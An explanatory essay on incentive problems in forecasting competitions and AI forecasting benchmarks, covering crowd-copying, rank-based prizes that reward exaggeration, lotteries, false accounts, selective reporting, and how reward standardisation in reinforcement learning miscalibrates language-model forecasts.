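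Employers later judge the managers by how the investment turned out and by whether they made the same choice. Because smart managers tend to see the same thing, disagreement suggests that at least one of them is dumb. The second manager may therefore copy the first even when his own signal points the other way. If both are wrong, employers may decide that two smart people were unlucky together. Agreement would not protect the second manager like this if smart managers' errors were independent rather than shared.

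In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study forecasters who want clients to think they are well informed. Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2%, and one forecaster's research points to 6%. She gives the two figures equal weight, so her honest forecast is 4%. A client who assumes she is honest can work out that her research pointed to 6%. But she expects inflation of 4%, so she would look better informed if the client thought her research had pointed to 4%. She therefore reports 3%, which is closer to the consensus than her honest forecast.

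Clients who know about this incentive will stop taking her forecasts at face value. In the model's equilibrium, forecasts are no longer biased towards the consensus, but they become less precise, so clients still learn less than she knows. Ottaviani and Sørensen find the opposite distortion in contests with a single winner, where forecasters exaggerate their differences.

The evidence on stock analysts is mixed. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000), Hong, Kubik and Solomon found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over forecasts far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. This fits the reputational theory, but they may also rely on others because they have less information of their own.

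Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) tried to separate these explanations in *Who Herds?* If an analyst's forecast is an honest midpoint, actual earnings should fall above or below it equally often, whether or not the forecast is above the consensus. An analyst who herds stops too close to the consensus, so when the forecast is above the consensus, earnings will usually exceed the forecast. Bernhardt and colleagues found the reverse, with analysts tending to move further from the consensus than their information justified.

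The two findings are compatible, because beginners may stay closer to the consensus than experienced analysts do while analysts as a group exaggerate their differences from it. But the second study shows that similar forecasts alone are poor evidence of herding, because analysts read many of the same company reports.

### Learning from the crowd

Good forecasters should pay attention to what others think. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. A forecaster then finds independent evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Multiplying the odds by four gives 1 to 1, so her best forecast is 50%.

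If she had ignored the crowd and started from even odds, the same evidence would have taken her to 80%. Moving from 80% to 50% improves her forecast because it uses what the crowd knows. Moving further, to 25%, to avoid standing out would discard her own evidence. Both moves bring her closer to the crowd, so an observer who sees only one forecast can't tell which kind of move she made. Over many questions, an analysis like that of Bernhardt and colleagues could detect whether she regularly stays closer to the crowd than her evidence warrants.

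Even an honest update on the crowd's forecast can cause problems when a platform averages forecasts. Suppose nine people share the same information and say 20%. A tenth forecaster sees their forecasts, combines them with her own evidence, and enters 50%, which is the best forecast from all the evidence. The mean rises to only 23%, because her forecast already includes the crowd's information and averaging counts it again. A platform could learn more by collecting her forecast before she sees the crowd's, and then letting her update.

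### Hiding the crowd forecast

In November 2021 Metaculus began hiding the crowd forecast for a period after a question opens, so that early forecasters have nothing to copy. It illustrated the effect with a $1,000 tournament in which three people compete against a bot that waits for the crowd's median forecast to appear and then copies it. With the median hidden for half of the time, the bot still wins $68, more than the $45 won by the least accurate person. It would win about twice as much if the median were always visible.

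Metaculus could close this gap by giving extra weight to forecasts made during the hidden period. If coverage counted only during that period, the bot had zero coverage and won nothing. All Metaculus tournaments with a hidden period had used this weighting up to April 2022. In 2024, Metaculus replaced it with a prize formula that doesn't use coverage. Under that formula, a copier who arrives when the crowd forecast appears gets 0 for the hidden days and can earn positive peer scores afterwards.

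A slightly more sophisticated bot can enter 50% while the median is hidden and copy the median later. Metaculus estimated from data on two past tournaments that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of each question's duration would have put this bot in the bottom half of the rankings, with very little prize money. But Metaculus later said that the median is usually hidden for two or three days, which is 20% to 30% of a ten-day question but less than 1% of a year-long one. A developer could also now replace the 50% with a language model's quick guess, which would make the bot harder to beat while the median is hidden.

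Forecasters can't copy the crowd forecast if they are scored on the forecasts they hold when it first appears. Metaculus uses spot scores of this kind in its main tournaments for AI systems. For its spring 2026 comparison of bots with Pro Forecasters, it also hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots.

Hiding one platform's forecast doesn't stop people from copying another's. If Polymarket or Kalshi has a market on the same event, forecasters can see its price from the first day. Organisers can reduce this by choosing questions for which no good probability is easy to look up, but this excludes many of the events people care about most.

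### Metaculus's reply on copying

After the 2023 redesign, a reader asked whether anyone could collect endless points by entering the crowd forecast on every question. Metaculus agreed that someone who always copied the crowd forecast would get a high total on the baseline leaderboard, which adds up scores measured against a forecast of 50%. It said hidden periods reduced the problem "somewhat" and that it would monitor users' behaviour and act if copying became an issue.

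Among other ideas, it was considering an accuracy measure that leaves out forecasts equal to the crowd forecast or within a set distance of it. Copiers could avoid this filter by moving their forecasts just outside that distance. If the crowd forecast is correct, moving 3 percentage points away from it worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0009. The filter would also remove the forecasts of people who reached the same number independently, and their agreement is useful to someone who wants to know whether the crowd is right.

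A platform that monitors for copying can't easily identify someone who reads the median, rounds it and adds a paragraph of reasons, though it can identify an account that matches the median to the decimal point within seconds of every change.

### AI forecasters that can see market prices

Researchers who test AI models have to decide whether to show them the crowd forecast. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites early ForecastBench results in which the best model scored 0.122 on market questions with the crowd forecast and 0.136 without it. Lower scores are better, but some of the improvement may come from copying the crowd forecast.

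*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater's AI laboratory, compares models with the market price on 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets. The early model with the best overall results had market prices in its prompt and scored 0.109. The price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by copying it. Another early model did best on these questions, but it only matched the price's score.

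The AIA Forecaster runs several AI agents that search for news independently, then has a supervisor agent investigate their disagreements. Alur and colleagues tested its forecasts with and without search, and with and without the market price. They blocked access to the main prediction market sites, so the system received prices only when the researchers supplied them.

| Information used | Brier score (lower is better) |
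|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.116 |
| Language model with the price | 0.103 |
| Price alone | 0.096 |
| Language model with search | 0.085 |
| Language model with search and the price | 0.075 |

Without search, the model scored better when it was given the market price, but still worse than the price alone. With search, the system beat the price without seeing it, and adding the price improved its score further. Alur and colleagues warn that access to prices can hide differences in ability that matter on questions that have no market. For instance, a client asking about a supplier's bankruptcy may have no price to give the system.

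Based on ForecastBench figures from August 2026, a model that repeated the market price on every market question would have a difficulty-adjusted Brier score equal to the mean difficulty, 0.0769, or a Brier Index of 72.3. The superforecasters had 75.6, so a model with no forecasting ability could come within about three points of them by copying.

Two other 2026 results come from systems that had no crowd forecast to copy. In *TimeSeek*, none of the ten models, which couldn't see the market price, beat the market overall. In Metaculus's spring tournament, a team of the ten best bots finished 1.25 points per question behind the Pros, whose forecasts it couldn't see. The 95% interval ran from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. Neither study tested the same system with and without access to the crowd forecast, so neither shows how much access would have helped.

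### Scoring what a forecaster adds

A score measured against the crowd forecast gives exactly zero to a forecaster who copies the crowd, but it still ranks that forecaster above anyone who does worse than the crowd. This can undervalue forecasters who have new information. Alur and colleagues tested the AIA Forecaster on 1,610 forecasts, made at five dates for each of 322 heavily traded markets. It scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111, where lower is better, so a forecaster who copied the market price would have ranked above the AIA Forecaster.

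Yet a weighted average of the market price and the AIA Forecaster, with about a third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster, scored 0.106, better than either alone. The AIA Forecaster's errors differed from the market's, so averaging the two forecasts cancelled some of them. Averaging the price with a copy of itself would have left the score at 0.111.

Organisers could therefore score forecasters by how much adding their forecasts improves the crowd forecast. This would give the AIA Forecaster some credit and a copier none. But a forecaster's contribution depends on who else is in the crowd, and the organiser has to choose how to weight the forecasts without knowing the outcomes. To test the combination fairly, Alur and colleagues left out one observation at a time, estimated the weights from the rest, and scored the combined forecast on the one left out.

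On the 76 easier questions, the same method gave the AIA Forecaster most of the weight, and adding the price slightly worsened its score, from 0.075 to 0.079. The 0.075 matches the score of the version that already had the price, which would explain why adding it again didn't help.

### How small an edge over the market is

In Foresight Arena, AI agents submit sealed forecasts on Polymarket questions, so they can't see each other's answers before the deadline. Each agent gets an ordinary Brier score and an Alpha Score, which is the Brier score of the market price at the deadline minus the agent's own. A positive Alpha Score means the agent beat the market. An agent that copied the deadline price exactly would get an Alpha Score of 0 on every question, however the questions resolved.

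Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect real advantages over a heavily traded market to be about 0.01 to 0.03. They base this estimate on published benchmark scores and the argument that such markets are already close to calibrated, not on results from their own platform. Still, it fits the other evidence. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 on ForecastBench, and the AIA Forecaster beat it by 0.021 when given search and the market price.

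Advantages this small are hard to distinguish from luck. If an agent differs from the price by 15 percentage points on questions that are about equally likely to resolve either way, the standard deviation of its advantage on a single question is 0.15, more than seven times a true average advantage of 0.02. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an organiser needs about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02 with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 would require about 1,400.

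These numbers depend on how far the agent moves from the price. An agent that is exactly right and differs from the price by 10 points has an expected advantage of 0.1² = 0.01, but its results also vary less. By the same formula, it would need only about 620 forecasts. The superforecasters' lead is based on 57 resolved market questions and the AIA Forecaster's on 76, which are far too few even by this standard.

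Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also ran a simulation with 350 forecasts per agent. On the leaderboard, the simulated agents have the names of real AI models, but the results don't measure those models' ability. Three agents with some knowledge of the true probabilities beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of these leads was statistically significant. Two others copied the market price with random errors added, and both scored worse than the market. In this simulation, an agent that copied the price exactly would have beaten both noisy copiers, and its score would not have differed significantly from those of the three informed agents.

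## Rankings, prizes and multiple entries

Most forecasting competitions turn scores into ranks and reward only the people near the top. The Good Judgment Project gave the title of superforecaster to its best 2%, and Netflix once offered $1 million to the team that could best predict how its users would rate films. A single large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is cheaper to administer. But these rewards give forecasters a reason to be dishonest, even when the underlying score is proper.

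### Why finishing first rewards exaggeration

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters competing for one prize on one question. One believes the event has an 80% chance, and her rival reports 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she wins whenever it does happen. Exaggerating worsens her expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1825, but by her own estimate it raises her chance of winning from 20% to 80%.

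The best forecaster may have no chance of winning by reporting honestly. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) describe three people who forecast a coin flip at 50%, 90% and 10%. The person who correctly says 50% always loses, because one of the other two is always closer to the outcome. She can win only by reporting above 90% or below 10%.

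Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts maximize a forecaster's expected score, but her chance of finishing first also depends on how widely her score varies. Suppose 20 points are enough to win a tournament, and a forecaster expects 10 points with a standard deviation of 5. If scores are roughly normally distributed, she has about a 2% chance of winning. If exaggerating her forecasts lowers her expected score to 8 but raises the standard deviation to 8, her chance rises to about 7%. For a forecaster who expects 25 points, losing 2 expected points and raising the standard deviation from 5 to 8 would cut the chance of winning from 84% to 65%, so he should avoid risks, perhaps by staying close to his rivals' forecasts.

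Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) analysed competition between two forecasters in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*. In the model, as Witkowski and colleagues summarise it, both people forecast a single event, and each wants some mixture of a payment based on a proper score and a bonus for beating the other. Forecasters who care about their relative rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

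At least one winner has described doing something like this. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, runs an annual contest to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, which won prizes. Witkowski and colleagues point out that this hurts the organiser, because the forecasts aren't the entrants' best estimates and the entrants spend effort predicting each other.

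Some exaggeration can make a crowd forecast more accurate, because averages are often too cautious. Lichtendahl and others found in a 2013 model that a simple average of exaggerated forecasts was more accurate than one of honest forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging in practice, and that these methods can use honest reports.

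### Simulated tournaments

Sempere and Lawsen used simulations to estimate how much a forecaster can gain. One perfect predictor faced 30 opponents in a tournament of five questions with numerical answers. The computer drew each answer from a bell-shaped distribution, typically with a standard deviation of about 20 units. The perfect predictor knew that distribution exactly, while the opponents guessed its centre and width with errors. Everyone submitted a full distribution and was scored by the rule Metaculus used at the time.

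The perfect predictor finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she forecast honestly. A person drawn at random from the 31 would do so 9.7% of the time, so perfect knowledge helped surprisingly little over five questions. Her chance rose to 16.2% when she shifted the centre of one forecast by 50 units and changed its standard deviation by 12, and to 17.3% when she changed the standard deviations of two forecasts by 10 units each and left their centres alone.

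Each figure comes from 5,000 simulated tournaments, so its standard error is about half a percentage point. The gain from distorting one forecast is therefore fairly certain to be real, but the further gain from distorting a second could be chance. Sempere and Lawsen also picked the best result from many combinations of distortions, which tends to overstate the gain.

A simulation with ten Yes-or-No questions included 25 skilled forecasters and 10 unskilled ones, whose errors could be four times as large. Ten of the skilled forecasters were honest, ten made all their forecasts slightly more extreme, and five changed their forecast closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. Those five reached the top five most often. The honest skilled forecasters did so least often, behind even the unskilled ones, some of whom got lucky.

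Moving one forecast from 50% to 100% improves the average Brier score over ten questions by 0.025 if the guess is right and worsens it by 0.075 if it is wrong, so on average the move worsens the score. But when only the top five places count, finishing last is no worse than finishing sixth, so the move can still make sense.

### More questions and correlated questions

The incentive to exaggerate weakens as a tournament gets longer. A forecaster's advantage grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. Ana's expected lead over the crowd on her hard questions is about a fifth of a standard deviation after 5 questions and a full standard deviation after 100. In Sempere and Lawsen's simulations, the gain from distorting a single forecast was much smaller after about ten questions.

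Ten questions are not enough in a large field, however. Sempere and Lawsen also simulated 100 participants on 30 numerical questions. The perfect predictor reached the top five about 10% of the time, compared with about 15% for forecasters whose distributions were centred slightly off. With so many rivals, some will make errors that happen to improve their scores.

Extra questions also help less if they depend on the same event. Suppose that 40 of the 100 questions in an AI benchmark depend on who wins an election, and that each of the two candidates has a 50% chance. If a developer's model gives one candidate 90% on all 40 questions and that candidate wins, the model scores 0.01 on each, instead of the 0.25 for an honest forecast. This improves its average over all 100 questions by 0.096, more than five times the superforecasters' lead over the market on ForecastBench. If the other candidate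 wins, the average worsens by 0.224, but the developer can avoid drawing attention to the result. A developer with two models could use each to back a different candidate.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where all the questions are copies of one another, no competition rule can reliably find the best forecaster, however many questions there are. Metaculus typically changes the weight of a question that is highly correlated with others in the tournament. If the 40 election questions together counted as one, the successful gamble would improve the average by only 0.004.

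### Prizes that rise with the score

An organiser can avoid a sharp boundary between winners and losers by making prizes rise smoothly with the score. Metaculus's squared prizes, mentioned in the previous section, work this way, although anyone with a negative total peer score gets nothing. Each extra point adds more to the prize of someone who already has many points. According to Metaculus, this encourages people to forecast every question and to forecast early.

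Squaring also rewards risk. The expected square of a total equals the square of its mean plus its variance, so an entrant can gain from a more variable total even if its mean is somewhat lower. For example, a certain total of 100 has a square of 10,000, while an even chance of 50 or 150 has an expected square of 12,500 and so earns 25% more money on average.

Suppose an entrant expects 100 points from other questions and thinks a new one has a 60% chance of resolving Yes, while everyone else forecasts 50%. An honest forecast earns her 18.2 points after a Yes and loses her 22.3 after a No. If she reports 70%, she gains 33.6 or loses 51.1. The exaggeration lowers her expected score on the question from +2.0 to −0.2 but raises her expected prize by about 8%, if her score has little effect on the total to be divided.

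If she expected 1,000 points from the other questions, reporting 70% would lower her expected prize, and her best report would be about 61%. The two strategies break even at about 290 points, roughly the total of someone who averages +10 over 30 questions. So squaring mainly gives people with low expected totals an incentive to misreport. Metaculus says its method is "essentially proper" in a tournament with enough independent questions, and the example supports this for entrants whose totals grow with the number of questions.

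### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues designed a competition that has a single winner but still rewards honesty. The organiser draws the winner at random, and each entrant's chance of winning depends on his or her score. They prove that some randomness is unavoidable. A rule without randomness has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so the rule can't always make the honest report strictly better than every other.

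For one question with n entrants, the organiser first converts each Brier score into 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. Each entrant starts with an equal chance of 1/n, which the organiser adjusts by comparing the entrant's score with the average of the others:

**chance of winning = 1/n + (own score − average of the others' scores)/n.**

The entrants' chances of winning are never negative and always add up to 1. Entrants can't affect each other's scores, so they maximise their chance of winning by maximising their own expected score, which requires honest forecasts. Dividing each score by the total score would not work, because that total depends on the outcome.

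With this lottery, the person who says 50% in the coin-flip example has the best chance.

| Report | Chance of winning if Yes | Chance of winning if No | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| 90% | 50.7% | 10.7% | 30.7% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 50.7% | 30.7% |

If she switched to 100%, her average chance would fall to 30.3%.

With several questions, the organiser can average each person's chances of winning across the questions and draw one winner. This gives everyone an incentive to report honestly even if the questions are correlated, but in a field of n forecasters nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, which is 2% for 100 forecasters. If the questions are independent, the organiser can instead hold a separate lottery for each, award the winner a point, and give the prize to whoever has the most points. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches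 100% as the number of questions grows.

But it grows slowly. Frongillo and colleagues consider one perfect forecaster among many who are always certain and always wrong. In a field of 100, the perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each point, and each of the others has about a 1% chance. Over 100 questions, she wins two points on average, but there is a more than 80% chance that at least one of the 99 others wins four or more.

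Frongillo and colleagues prove that the number of questions the lottery needs grows with n log n, where n is the number of entrants. If everyone were honest and the organiser chose the top score, log n would be enough. By their formulas, choosing someone within 0.1 of the best average squared error, with 95% confidence and 100 entrants, takes at most about 440,000 questions with the lottery and about 1,500 with honest entrants. These are worst-case guarantees, so a typical contest might need far fewer. But the 2017 basketball contest had 442 entrants, and they count the equivalent of only 2,278 events in it. That figure matches the number of possible pairings among 68 teams, although the teams play only 67 games.

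They also propose a lottery that is only approximately honest. Each extra point of total score multiplies an entrant's odds of winning by the same small factor, so no single question has much effect on the result. In the example above, any report more than 1 percentage point from the entrant's true belief would lower their chance of winning, whatever the others did. The number of questions needed then grows only with log n, as it does when everyone is honest. But the formula has a large constant, so their guarantee still requires about 166,000 questions in the example.

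Sempere and Lawsen warn that forecasters may care more about being known as the best than about winning the prize, and that they can choose which of their results to publicise. Someone who loses a prize lottery can still advertise having had the highest score. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, though organisers might then have to offer more money.

### False accounts

Forecasters can also improve a relative score by worsening the forecasts they are compared with. Sempere and Lawsen describe someone who opens many false accounts and uses them to enter bad forecasts on the questions she has answered. Suppose Ana says 60% and nine others say 50%. Her peer score is +18 after a Yes and −22 after a No. If she adds ten false accounts, five saying 1% and five saying 99%, her peer score is positive either way, at +103 after a Yes and +63 after a No.

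The other nine forecasters gain too, so Ana doesn't move up the rankings if everyone has answered the same questions. The tactic works best on questions that few of her rivals have answered. Scoring forecasters relative to the crowd's median would protect against this version of the tactic, because the false forecasts are balanced and leave the median at 50%.

Lotteries are vulnerable in a different way, because each account gets its own chance of winning. If ten equally accurate people enter and one of them opens nine more accounts with the same forecasts, that person's chance of winning rises from 10% to 53%. An organiser therefore needs to check identities as well as choose a good scoring rule.

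### The best of twenty models

A developer can openly enter many versions of a model and publicise only the best result. Suppose 20 versions are all as accurate as the crowd in the long run, and the difference between each version's Brier score and the crowd's has a standard deviation of 0.15 per question. Over 50 questions, the standard deviation of the average difference is 0.15/√50 = 0.021. The best of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations better than the mean, so the best version would beat the crowd by about 0.040 on average.

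That is more than twice the superforecasters' lead over the market on ForecastBench, even though none of the versions has any advantage. Tested alone, a lead this large would look statistically significant, with about a 3% probability of arising by chance. The chance that at least one of the 20 versions passes a one-sided test at the 5% level is 64%.

Real versions of a model make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. If their scores had a correlation of 0.75, the best version's expected lead would be 0.020. Using 500 questions instead of 50 would also reduce the lead, to about 0.013 for independent versions. A client can remove the bias by testing the chosen version on new questions, where its expected lead is zero. Readers who know that the developer entered 20 versions can at least apply a stricter test.

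### Choosing the measure

Developers can also choose which measure to report. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark based on Kalshi markets. They tested 23 models, counting different settings of the same model separately, on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. They ranked the models and the market price by Brier score, calibration error and the average return from betting $1 in each market on the side that was better value given the model's forecast.

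| Forecaster | Rank by Brier score | Rank by calibration | Rank by return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 4 | 2 | 19 |
| o3 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Market price | 3 | 19 | 10 |

Three different models therefore ranked first, depending on the measure. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest return even though it lost money, getting back an average of 98 cents per dollar bet. The 95% interval for that figure runs from about 89 cents to $1.08, so its lead over many of the others could be luck. When Yang and colleagues adjusted returns for their variability, Claude Opus 4.1 fell to 14th and o3 came first.

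Brier scores and betting returns can also rank models differently for good reasons. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 60% and a market price of 50 cents. A model that forecasts 45% has a better expected Brier score than one that forecasts 90%. But it bets on No and loses an average of 10 cents a contract, while the overconfident model bets on Yes and gains an average of 10 cents. A trader and a government department might reasonably prefer different models.

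Rankings by a single measure can be quite stable. Yang and colleagues found that five representative models kept the same order by Brier score when sports questions were cut from about three-quarters of the set to a quarter. The problem arises when a developer picks a measure after seeing the results. Announcing the main measure before the questions resolve, or publishing the results on every measure, would prevent this.

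### Keeping information from rivals

Prizes can also strengthen the incentive to withhold information from rivals. One top-ten Metaculus forecaster described to Sempere and Lawsen commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that it was better not to share. After the first round of a $50,000 Metaculus tournament on AI progress, the organisers began requiring at least three comments from each participant, but participants can meet that requirement without sharing anything valuable.

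Forecasters might also spread false information. In July 2017 a group called Delphi Analytica published a suspicious poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the prediction market PredictIt, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. A political scientist who looked into the case thought the people behind it mainly wanted to troll the press, and that any trading profit was a secondary motive. Sempere and Lawsen don't consider misleading information an urgent problem on forecasting platforms, though they think it could become one as the prizes grow.

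Forecasters often cooperate despite these incentives. Sempere and Lawsen describe healthy communities on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, where people frown on anyone who seeks an advantage at others' expense. Forecasters who share their reasoning can also benefit themselves, because others may point out a flaw in it. Staying silent doesn't hide everything on a platform that displays individual forecasts, since a forecast of 100% from someone with a good record suggests private information. Sempere and Lawsen wrote in 2021, when cash prizes were fairly new on Metaculus, and were unsure whether these habits would survive larger prizes.

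Sempere and Lawsen also suggest paying forecasters partly for the accuracy of the crowd forecast, so that people gain from improving it. The organiser must pay each person directly according to the combined score, because using that score to divide a fixed prize would make the forecasters rivals again. But the organiser then can't know the total cost in advance, which Sempere and Lawsen admit makes the scheme unattractive to funders.

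## Training an AI model on forecast scores

An AI developer can use forecast scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model forecasts questions that have already resolved, and a training program scores the forecasts and adjusts the model to make forecasts like the high-scoring ones more often. Any habit that improves the score can then become more common, even if it doesn't reflect knowledge of the world.

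### The training loop

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions such as whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. For this question, the model received news published by the information cutoff of 15 January, and a separate program used later articles to determine the outcome.

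The model answered each question eight times, each time writing its reasoning and then a probability. The answers differed because language models generate text partly at random. The training program scored all eight answers against the outcome and subtracted their average from each score. It then adjusted the model to make the answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

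In this example, a group has four answers and the reward is the negative of the Brier score, so a higher reward is better.

| Forecast | Reward if No | Reward minus average | Reward if Yes | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.01 | +0.115 | −0.81 | −0.285 |
| 20% | −0.04 | +0.085 | −0.64 | −0.115 |
| 30% | −0.09 | +0.035 | −0.49 | +0.035 |
| 60% | −0.36 | −0.235 | −0.16 | +0.365 |

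Training on a single question can move the model away from the true probability. If that probability is 30%, the question will probably resolve No, and the 10% answer is then reinforced most. But averaged over both outcomes, the 30% answer gains 0.035 and the 20% answer gains 0.025, while the other two lose. Over thousands of questions, the adjustments therefore favour the probability that the evidence supports.

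With a log reward, subtracting the group's average from each answer's reward gives a peer score on a slightly smaller scale. Metaculus leaves a forecaster's own score out of the average, while the training program includes it, which shrinks every difference by the same proportion (one-eighth in a group of eight). The program compares each answer with the model's other answers and weights it by its margin over the average, so there is no extra reward for ranking first that would encourage exaggeration.

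The 30% answer beats the group's average score whether or not the event happens, because it equals the group's mean forecast. A forecaster who copies the crowd's mean gets the same advantage. The margin of 0.035 is the variance of the four forecasts. Training therefore tends to move a model's answers closer to each other as well as closer to the truth.

### Dividing by the group's spread

Subtracting the average preserves the incentive for honesty because it changes every reward in the group by the same amount. The answer with the best expected score is the same before and after the subtraction.

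Many developers then divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is a standard step in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training models on mathematics and programming, where an answer is either right or wrong. In forecasting, this division causes the same problem as standardised scores on a leaderboard, because the standard deviation depends on how the question resolves.

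Suppose the true probability is 70% and a group's forecasts are 60%, 70% and 80%. The standard deviation of their Brier scores is 0.049 after a Yes and 0.114 after a No. Dividing by these numbers shrinks the lessons of a No more than those of a Yes, so the training aims too high. In a large group, approximately,

**odds aimed for = true odds × (spread after a No ÷ spread after a Yes).**

The true odds here are 7 to 3, and the spread after a No is about 2.3 times the spread after a Yes, so training pushes the forecasts towards odds of about 5.4 to 1, or 84%. Once the forecasts cluster around 84%, the spread after a No is about five times the spread after a Yes, and training pushes them towards about 92%. The forecasts keep moving towards 100%, or towards 0% if the true probability is below 50%.

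Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this pattern in two experiments that used the log score as the reward. In the first, they simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each category with its own true probability of Yes, and used a minimal model that could forecast from 1% to 99%. With the division, the model's forecasts converged to 1% for categories with a true probability below 50% and to 99% for those above. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it.

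In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, predicted whether reducing the activity of a given gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in human cells. Bereket and Leskovec scored its predictions against laboratory results. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

If a forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of Yes, the two versions of Qwen were right about equally often (67% and 68% of the time), so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the damage. Two other common training methods, which don't divide by the group's spread, also produced well-calibrated models.

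Bereket and Leskovec calculated that a Brier reward would have the same bias but did not train a model with one. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, tried both rewards on questions about real events. With each reward, the division made the forecasts worse but did not significantly change how often the model's top choice was correct. They also prove that on questions with several possible answers, the division can flatten the probabilities or shift them between answers, though in their runs it made the probabilities too extreme.

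Capping the log score's penalty can also make the score slightly improper. Ye and colleagues treat any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, so a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.05% chance gets a slightly better expected score by reporting 0%.

### Five proper rules and five forecasters

Turtel and colleagues, who include Philip Tetlock, left out the division and compared five proper scoring rules as rewards. For each rule, they trained a fresh copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions built from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. The questions covered subjects from geopolitics to sport and resolved 7 to 90 days after the forecast. They kept another 965 questions for testing.

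Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), and two scores called Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8). The Beta scores are easiest to understand by imagining clients who each act only if a forecast exceeds their own threshold, and who lose something when it falls on the wrong side. The Brier score weights every threshold from 0% to 100% equally. Beta(2,8) gives more weight to low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) puts 90% of its weight between 30% and 70%.

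The table shows the results on the test questions. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen question that resolved Yes had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that resolved No. Length is the average number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model wrote per forecast.

| Reward used in training | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) | Length in tokens |
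|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

All five rewards improved the model's forecasts on questions it had not trained on. The Brier reward lowered the Brier score by 0.021, with a 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.031. Answering every test question with 28.5%, the share that resolved Yes, would have given a score of 0.204. The untrained model was 0.018 better than this baseline, so training with the Brier reward roughly doubled its advantage.

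Some of this improvement is possible without training. Taking the median of five forecasts from the untrained model lowered its Brier score to 0.179, about a third of the gain from training. Taking the median also improved the trained models' scores, lowering the Brier-trained model's to 0.161.

The five rules have the same ideal answer on every question, but training on them produced different forecasters. The log reward cut the calibration error by more than half, while Beta(8,8) barely reduced it. A model with limited training never reaches the ideal answer on every question, and the rules differ in how much they reward each correction. On a question that resolves Yes, moving from 5% to 10% improves the log score as much as moving from 50% to 100%. The first move improves the Brier score only 37% as much as the second. Beta(8,8) gives almost no reward for correcting low probabilities,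 which may explain its poor calibration on a set where most questions resolved No.

Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how much of each improvement came from correcting forecasts that were too high or too low on average (bias), responding better to relevant evidence (information), and reducing random variation (noise). The log and Brier rewards produced almost equal improvements, but information accounted for about 37% of the gain with the Brier reward and 13% with the log reward. The log reward reduced noise more. A client who acts on single forecasts might therefore prefer the model trained with the log reward, but the Brier model might be better for one who can reduce noise by averaging several forecasts.

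Most of these comparisons use a single training run per rule, so some of the differences could be due to chance. When Turtel and colleagues trained the log and Brier versions three times each, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and discrimination was equal. The calibration error of the log-trained models ranged from 0.031 to 0.063. The differences in information and noise were consistent across the runs.

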